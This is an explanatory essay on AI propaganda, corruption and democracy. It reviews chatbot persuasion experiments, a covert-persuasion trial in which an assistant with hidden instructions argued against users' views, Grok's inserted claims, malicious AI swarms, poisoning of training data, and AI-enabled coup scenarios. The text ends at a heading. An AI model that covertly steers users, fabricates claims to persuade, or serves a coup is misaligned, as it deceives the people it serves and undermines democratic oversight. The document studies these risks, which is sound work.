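# AI, propaganda and corruption as threats to democracy, and the choice between state control of information and openness

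## Propaganda, corruption and the two remedies

In a democracy, the people hold political power, and in most modern democracies they exercise it mainly by voting for representatives. Voters can use this power effectively only if they can find out what a government has done and what its rivals propose. Between elections, much of the work of checking the government falls to the courts, legislature, opposition and press. All of these checks, including voters, can stop or remove a government, but they offer little protection if somebody can buy them.

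Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because the widely used large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT produce language. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues point out that democratic politics consists largely of language: candidates make speeches, legislators draft laws, interest groups lobby and citizens argue. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over five years, and the experts placed both false information and the centralisation of power among the five most severe. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they gave five risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, including the centralisation of power but not false information. These ratings are opinions about the future, not measured frequencies.

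### Beliefs and incentives

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move a public towards the sender's ends. Its content can be true or false, so an honest election poster counts. The more troubling kind is the influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. One common form is astroturfing, which means faking spontaneous public support or opposition on behalf of a hidden sponsor. Influence operations can also use deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

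Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain, including bribery, vote buying and rigged contracts. It works through incentives, while propaganda works through beliefs. A rebuttal does not stop an official who signs a rigged contract for a fee, because the official already knows the contract is rigged. Nor does an audit of public contracts help a voter who sincerely believes a forged recording.

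Corruption and propaganda reinforce each other. People with money can buy newspapers and television stations, or bribe their owners, to spread propaganda. In the 1990s, Peru's government bribed television owners along with judges and legislators. Voters who hear nothing about the bribes, or hear that the accusers are traitors, have no reason to vote the bribers out. Real corruption also gives propagandists their best material. Karl Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, observed that fascist parties offered few concrete plans and became specific only when they attacked actual failings of democracy, including parliamentary corruption.

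### What AI changes

The most obvious change is that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. A language model can write a passable campaign message in seconds. Summerfield and colleagues, who reviewed the early persuasion trials, thought the main new capacity was producing messages quickly and cheaply at a roughly human level.

Conversation may matter more than the volume of propaganda. Canvassers who talk to people on their doorsteps have durably changed attitudes to immigration and transgender rights. A canvasser can talk to only one household at a time, but a chatbot can hold that sort of conversation with a very large number of people at once.

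AI can also produce fake persons in large numbers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they posted much the same thing at much the same time, whereas the members of a swarm can differ in slang, tone and posting hours. Swarms do damage because people sensibly adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. Agreement among a hundred neighbours is decent evidence if each of them thought about the question separately, but almost no evidence if one operator wrote all hundred opinions. Much of this is still projection. *Automated Disinformation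 and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, described the full capabilities of swarms in October 2026 as "emerging rather than entrenched".

Chatbots are also becoming a source of news, so a slight slant in their answers could reach everyone who asks. Outsiders can try to introduce this slant. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains, but the pages are clumsy and few people visit them. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's real target is the software that gathers text for language models. Planted material should work best in a data void, a question on which little reliable material exists yet, because there it can fill search results and chatbot answers.

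AI could make corruption easier by reducing the number of people a leader needs to carry it out. A leader who wants to steal an election, or to stay on after losing one, needs clerks to alter the records and police to clear the streets. Each of them can refuse, ask for money or talk to a journalist later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats this dependence as a check in itself, because a government that antagonises its soldiers and police, or does too much harm to the people they come from, risks being left undefended. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes a more extreme scenario in which leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them.

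Nobody has staged such a coup. According to the online summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the scenario concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and even dictators still rely on other people today. But a ruler who could replace accomplices with AI would not need to bribe them, so people who track corruption could see fewer bribes while the checks on power got weaker.

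### The case for state control, and who holds the controls

State information control is government power to ban, block, correct, license or produce what the public sees. Its classic defence comes from Loewenstein, a German jurist who had left for the United States after the Nazis took power and wanted to know why Germany's democracy, the Weimar Republic, had let them destroy it.

Loewenstein argued that fascism had no real programme and was a technique for taking power. It relied on rights that democracies grant everyone, including legal recognition for parties, seats in parliament and a free press. He thought democracies could not reply in kind, because constitutional government appeals to reason and is bad at rousing crowds, but they could identify each device and pass a law against it. He acknowledged the objection that bans do not eliminate ideas. Germany had outlawed socialist activity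 from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back. He replied that a technique, unlike an idea, does not last once its targets recognise it. He also compared such bans to wartime measures, when democracies suspend some rights to survive and few people seriously object. His doctrine, known as militant democracy, holds that a democracy may restrict the freedoms of those who would use them to abolish it. Many constitutions written after 1945 adopted some version of it, Germany's most fully.

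*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) sorted the new European laws into fourteen groups. Some, such as the bans on private party armies, barely affected opinion. Others restricted speech directly. Czechoslovakia and Finland made it a crime to spread false rumours, and several states punished people for disparaging democratic institutions. Finland was one of Loewenstein's best examples. Its government curtailed the communists' rights in 1930, then used the same laws against the far-right Lapua movement when that movement attempted a rebellion, and the country stayed a democracy.

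The philosopher Karl Popper made a related point, the paradox of tolerance, in a 1945 footnote that people who favour bans now quote constantly. He wrote that a society that extends unlimited tolerance even to the intolerant will end up losing its tolerance. The political scientist Yascha Mounk reprints the whole note in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* and argues that it justifies much less than its admirers think. Popper called suppression "most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion can keep the intolerant in check. He claimed a right to use force because some movements forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols. Mounk concludes that only violence, or something close to it, justifies a ban. His reading seems slightly generous, because the note ends by placing any movement that preaches intolerance outside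 the law. But on either reading, Popper was worried about people who refuse to argue, and a false statement alone would not justify suppression.

The main objection to state control is that whoever holds the controls may be the threat. In an example from Loewenstein's own survey, the Austrian government of Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of left and right in May 1933, which looked like militant democracy. Nine months later it crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. Estonia's president used emergency powers against a fascist plot in 1934 and then ruled through a single party, though Loewenstein trusted that this was a transition. A new government can also inherit existing controls, as Hitler's did with Weimar's state-supervised radio when he became chancellor.

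Laws against propaganda can also protect corruption. Loewenstein admitted that the line between slander and justified criticism was "exceedingly dim". He described with approval a French press bill that would have made the author of a malicious attack on a public figure liable for damages even if the statement was proved true. Such a law would not adequately protect a newspaper that published evidence of a minister's bribes.

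More recent critics add that the threat to democracy has changed. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, argue that constitutional lawyers should now worry about slow decline, "death by a thousand cuts", and that older techniques of defence may no longer work. If the people eroding democracy hold office, they would control any power to ban subversives. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so a state body that polices information might well answer to one of those sources. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, grants that Loewenstein's model has significantly shaped European thinking but concludes that it can itself damage democracy.

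### The case for openness, and whether truth wins

Maximal openness means restricting as little information as possible and answering falsehood with rebuttal and disclosure. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought people hardly needed to be told any more that a free press protects against corrupt government. He focused on the harder claim that even a government acting with the people's full support has no right to silence an opinion.

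Mill gave four grounds for not silencing opinions. The silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. If the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice. In time they will also forget what it means, and it will stop affecting how they act. His underlying argument is that whoever forbids an opinion assumes their own infallibility, because they decide the question for everyone else without letting them hear the other side. Defenders of censorship reply that governments act on fallible judgment all the time, such as when they levy taxes or go to war. Mill answered that acting on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming the belief is true in order to prevent those attempts.

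78 years earlier, Mill had also answered a position very like Loewenstein's. Loewenstein wanted to stop fascist agitation because it was dangerous, and did not think he was settling a dispute about doctrine. For Mill, whether an opinion is dangerous is itself a matter of opinion, and people can be wrong about it in the same ways they can be wrong about doctrine. I think the two differ mainly because Loewenstein believed that a competent government can recognise a technique for destroying democracy, whereas Mill would have wanted that judgment left open to challenge like any other.

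Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought the argument for openness into American law in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), which objected to twenty-year prison sentences for publishing two leaflets. In its most quoted passage, he wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought to win acceptance in the competition of the market. He made an exception for speech that threatens harm so imminent that only an immediate check can save the country.

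In 1927, Louis Brandeis, who had joined that dissent, gave a reason more closely tied to self-government. He argued that public discussion is a political duty and that an inert people is the greatest menace to freedom. His remedy for falsehood was "more speech, not enforced silence", provided there is time for the answer to take effect. The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* traces the opinion's influence forward to 1969, when the Supreme Court ruled that government can generally punish speech only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

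Under openness, truth may still lose to volume and money. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill called it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has inherent power against the dungeon and the stake, and he remarked that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. He thought truth's real advantage was that somebody would rediscover it in the course of ages, but an election campaign lasts a few weeks. Brandeis's proviso that there be time to expose a falsehood is not met when a forged recording appears the night before the vote.

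Honest campaigners cannot simply run swarms of their own either. Schroeder and colleagues point out that such campaigners would have to give up the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective, while online platforms tend to reward outrage and can earn advertising money from the activity of fake accounts. Mounk notes that prejudice against minorities has declined over decades in many countries with fairly free debate. This is good evidence that free debate works over decades, but little evidence that it can work within a fortnight.

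Real policies fall between state control and openness, and so do the views of most theorists. Holmes and Brandeis accepted limits on speech in emergencies, and the Czechoslovak law that Loewenstein admired left the final say on dissolving a party to a court. Some measures restrict no opinions. Requiring parties to publish their accounts, for example, helps against both hidden propaganda and bribery. Loewenstein noted that continental Europe had no such public accounting in 1937, when fascist parties were apparently receiving secret foreign money. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true, and they propose outside audits and financial penalties. Someone must still decide which accounts are authentic, and a sudden burst of real public anger can look much like a coordinated campaign. The same researchers warn that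 governments could use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike.

### From reach to election result

To change an election, propaganda normally has to reach people, change what they believe, change what they do, and do so on a scale that alters the result. Evidence that it has done one of these does not show that it has done the next. A video with ten million views may have persuaded nobody, or may have been watched mostly by people who already agreed with it. Someone who tells a pollster that they have changed their mind may change it back, or stay at home on polling day. A surprising result after a propaganda campaign does not prove that the campaign caused it.

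Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election shows the gap between the first two steps. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and that research found no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. They add that the operation aimed to spread distrust too, which a measure of opinions and turnout may miss.

Researchers measure the middle steps with randomised trials. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 voters into two groups of 1,000 and invites one group to talk with a chatbot that favours candidate X. Afterwards, 430 people in the invited group support X, compared with 400 in the other.

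- **Percentage points (pp)** are the unit of difference between two percentages. Support is 43% in one group and 40% in the other, so the difference is 3 points. It is also a relative increase of 7.5%, which sounds more impressive and describes the same 30 people.
- **The intent-to-treat effect** is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Here it is 3 points, even if only 500 of the 1,000 opened the chat. If the invitation did nothing to the others, the effect on those 500 was 30 out of 500, or 6 points.
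- **A standard deviation (SD)** is a measure of how widely answers are spread, used to compare effects measured on different scales. Say the voters also rate X from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. A rise of 2.5 in the average rating is then 0.1 SD. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a rise of 0.15 would be the same size.

With groups this small, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 4 points either way, so chance could explain all of it. A convincing trial would need several thousand people in each group.

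Suppose the 3-point rise is real, and a campaign sends the same invitation to a tenth of the electorate. Support for X rises by 0.3 points overall. If half of that increase lasts until polling day and turns into votes, X gains 0.15 points. In a two-person race the rival loses the same amount, so the gap narrows by 0.3 points, enough to overturn a lead of 0.2 points but not one of 2 points.

Vote buying enters this chain at the third step, since a paid voter's beliefs can stay the same. Measuring its effect requires knowing how many people took the money, how many of them voted as agreed, and how many would have voted that way without the money.

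## Experiments on how far chatbots change political views

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually pay people to talk to a chatbot, so their experiments don't test how hard it is to reach voters. There is now strong evidence that such a conversation can change what people believe. Researchers have run fewer trials on whether people then act differently, or on how a chatbot can affect users who came to it for something else.

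### Nine minutes of argument

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led three of the main projects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, a set of three experiments in Britain with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint counts 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of individuals at more than 42,000.

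The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they raised mean agreement by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and his co-authors call these percentage points because the scale runs to 100, but 9.4 is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

Some participants read a 200-word argument by the same model instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than its written message did. For the newer GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the written messages alone moved people by about 7 points, so for these paid participants, reading an argument had most of the effect of a conversation.

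The "levers" are the factors that made some models more persuasive than others. Larger models were a little more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the participant's stated views and demographics added less than half a point on average, which should ease some of the long-standing worry about microtargeting.

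Hackenburg's team also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it without a company's safeguards, so restrictions on the largest commercial chatbots would not stop a determined group from building a persuasive one.

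### Why facts work, including false ones

The team tested eight styles of argument. Telling the chatbot to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method based on patient listening that has worked for human canvassers. Across the styles, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

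That is a correlation, and an instruction to use facts may also change a reply's length or tone. In a later, tougher test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 6 points further than they did. The gap narrowed to about 4 points after 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

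The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to type about 54. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the claims. But participants rated the slowed AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and their ratings of whether they felt understood fell only about half as much. The simplest reading is that the AI won by presenting people with more facts, or apparent facts, in the time available.

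Fact-checking in the *Levers* experiments rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer version of GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would shift views by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

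Lying in itself did not seem to help. When the team told one model to make information up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot short of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". If he is right, chatbots make false claims mostly because they are pushed to make more claims than accurate evidence can support.

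Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the listener suspected the speaker of making things up. This is a problem for anyone who relies on open debate, because a listener who cannot spot a false claim has no reason to look for a rebuttal.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. So the truth has no automatic advantage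 in these conversations, but accurate replies do reduce false beliefs among the people who receive them. Developers can also give accurate claims an advantage without any law requiring it.

### Candidates are harder to sell than policies, at least in America

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots during three national campaigns. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The shift towards Harris is small, but it is about four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

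In 2025 the team repeated the trial with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one in ten participants in those two countries reported changing their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The largest shift was among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. A likely explanation is that most Americans had settled their opinion of Trump years earlier, while few had formed one about psychedelics.

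Here too, the chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, although according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) they had been instructed to be respectful and fact-based.

These trials show that a chatbot can shift a stated preference between real candidates during a real campaign. The researchers recorded preferences and intentions, not votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That might have put some on their guard, but they had agreed to hear a case for the other side, which most voters never do. Each participant heard from only one chatbot. In an actual campaign both parties could run one, and much of the effect would presumably cancel out.

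### Persuading and mobilising

An election also depends on who votes. Persuading means changing the mind of someone who disagrees or is undecided, while mobilising means getting someone who already agrees to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026).

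Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot about a real petition, such as one calling for seats in parliament to match vote shares or one opposing facial recognition. The chatbot had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive messages from the campaign and click to sign. In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, with newer models and a new set of strategies, the increase was 19.7 points, or about 20 extra signatures for every 100 participants.

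Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a chatbot free to mix all the strategies added 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

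Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The coefficient was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. They compare conditions, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were also more likely to sign. With only eight strategies, a result of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. All eight also worked about equally well on signing, which leaves little variation to explain. The more convincing evidence is that participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated closely with the attitude effects in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85) but not at all with signing.

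This suggests that a chatbot might help a campaign most with its own lukewarm supporters. Opinion surveys would miss this effect because the supporters' opinions need not change. But signing a petition right after a friendly chat is much easier than voting three weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

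These changes in opinion also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Levers* experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the original change. In the candidate trials, about a third of the effect in the United States lasted that long. The longest follow-up was in the contest with human persuaders, where after a median of ten months the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. That some of the AI's effect remained after ten months suggests that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that talked to voters in spring would retain little of the effect by November unless it talked to them again.

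### Getting people to talk at all

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw an advertisement, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements.

From this and two other ways of recruiting people, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for online video advertisements. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that advertisements have only 1% of the effect outside a survey that they have in one, while chatbots keep their full effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge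 that their assumptions favour the chatbot, but the headline figures have been repeated more widely than this caveat.

The chatbots in that study were also only about as persuasive as advertisements once people were exposed to them. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 responses. A better model makes each conversation more persuasive but has no effect on the 99% of people who scroll past.

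Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that attention is what limits AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and takes the lack of visible real-world effects as evidence that the laboratory results do not carry over. They may not, but this evidence is weak. If 1% of an electorate talks to a chatbot and a tenth of those people change their vote, the result moves by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could detect from the returns.

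### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company can reach people who already use its chatbot without paying for their attention. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate a wider fear that whoever controls a chatbot could steer its users by changing its hidden instructions or its training. Grok's insertions were obvious, and the three researchers wanted to know how much a discreet attempt would change users' views.

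The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial one, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their earlier view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this only when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without the instruction, and 632 of them were due to have a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey at the end, much like the ones in the trials above.

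Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, whether the government should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, and its margin of error on the yes-or-no question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

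Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so if the hidden instruction did nothing to the other 40%, the effect on the people it reached was:

0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD

That is still only about a sixth of the 0.36 SD shift from an open conversation. If covert mentions had persuaded the users they reached as well as open conversations did, the covert group should have moved by 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22 SD. Missed users therefore account for a factor of about 1.7 in the roughly tenfold gap, and weaker persuasion among the users reached accounts for a factor of about 6.

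In a stricter calculation, Velez and colleagues count only people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD for this group. The upper end of the margin of error is 0.136 SD, well under half the effect of the open conversation.

The covert mentions may have had so little effect partly because they were short. The sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. This difference would matter if persuasion depends on the number of claims. Many of the mentions were also weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is rougher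 than the main one because the experiment did not assign people to have recent openings. Repetition did not obviously help. The third of users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

The timing of the measurement also favoured the open conversation. Participants answered the questions immediately after it, when its effect was at its peak, and the researchers dropped a planned follow-up four weeks later. If the effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month. That would be closer to four times the covert effect than ten times, if the covert effect had not faded.

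### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate how far chatbots change political views, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Much of their study's design supports this conclusion. They picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views and which fits naturally into talk about jobs and money. They paid users $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. When only a third of the covert group had come across the topic after five weeks, they gave all users an economics news story and suggested questions about money, which nearly doubled that share. Even with this help, the covert assistant had very little effect, and an attempt to change votes for a well-known candidate should have even less.

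Because of its choice of issue, the trial also did not test slanted answers to political questions that users raise themselves. Hardly anyone opens a chatbot to ask about basic income, but some people do ask about elections, and the chatbot can then answer at length. The researchers reply that such questions are rare, since only 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. But 0.7% of some 200,000 conversations is about 1,500, or nearly one for every two participants in eight weeks. Keen followers of politics, who are hard to persuade, probably account for many of them. Even so, a small share of conversations can involve a fair number of voters.

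The main experiment is also a narrow test of what a company could do, because it used a single cautious instruction. In an earlier pilot, the same team paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 SD compared with users of a balanced version, and by 0.10 SD three weeks later, but the effect was no longer detectable by the ninth week. So a hidden slant can work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject. A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade or skewing the sources it draws on, neither of which the main experiment tested.

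Pushing harder would raise the risk of getting caught. Users in the covert group were already slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and to feel it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks, or trust it less. The evidence so far that covert persuasion would hurt a company's business comes from survey answers by people who were being paid to keep chatting. They had also consented to a study that might show them persuasive material, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

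The total effect also depends on how many people a chatbot reaches. If a provider's chatbot reached 40% of an electorate and covertly moved support for a proposal by 1 point among them, support across the whole electorate would move by 0.4 points. A campaign using open conversations, which move people by 21 points, would move it by about 0.19 points if it showed every voter an advertisement as successful as the one on Meta, so that 0.9% of them talked to the bot. The covert method would have about twice the total effect, despite being 21 times weaker per person. The 1-point effect may not exist, and a trial would need something like 14 times as many people to detect it dependably. But effects per person aren't enough to judge which kind of persuasion is more dangerous, because a provider can reach all its users by adding a few lines of instructions.

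Applying the 10- or 20-point effects from survey experiments to everyone who uses a chatbot would therefore overstate the danger. The experiments may understate it for people who are more attached to a chatbot than these participants were, such as users of AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. None of these trials used a companion. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided bonds with them. In the covert trial, users who trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and four weeks with a research assistant is unlikely to create a close attachment.

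Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for a change. That would have exposed Grok in minutes. It would be harder with an assistant like theirs, which argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on what each had said before. An auditor with a new account and no recorded opinions might see nothing unusual, or might see two slants that cancel out on average. Auditors would need accounts with varied histories, or access to the hidden instructions.

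## The United States midterm elections of 2026

The American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. Foreign propagandists also used AI, and some voters asked chatbots for election news. Almost no laws restricted these uses. The elections therefore give some idea of how well openness works against AI propaganda, although much of that openness came from inaction rather than deliberate policy.

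### The rules

Congress has passed no law on AI in campaigns. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write a rule for AI advertisements, noting that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as a rival's campaign applies to any technology. Federal law also bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own advertisements, so a television station generally has to air a deepfake if a candidate's campaign pays for it.

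More than 30 states had passed some law on AI-made media in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly a requirement to label deepfakes, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Many of these laws apply only to campaigns, not to social media users who might spread the same material, according to a Reuters report reprinted in The Express Tribune (2026). In Texas, a bill to require labels passed the state House in 2025 but never became law, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

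Enforcement is also slow. Jonathan Lockwood posted many AI videos while running in Oregon's Republican congressional primary, which he lost in May. In July the state was still investigating whether he had broken its two-year-old disclosure law. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), described him as a test case for the law.

State laws that go beyond requiring labels have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement narrated by a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. California responded with two laws. One banned the malicious spread of deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the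 first law in October 2024 and struck down both in August 2025. He held that the first violated the First Amendment, partly because California could have relied on counter-speech, which is roughly Brandeis's remedy. He found that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. His ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but other states that try to ban deepfakes can expect the same argument.

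The federal government also did less to warn states about foreign propaganda. During 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, ended the federal cybersecurity agency's work on election misinformation and cut back the intelligence centre that dealt with foreign influence. Officials argued that such offices had become a way to press platforms to censor Americans. This common worry about state control deserves some weight, but much of the offices' work was finding out who was behind a message and telling people, which openness also requires.

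### 220 advertisements

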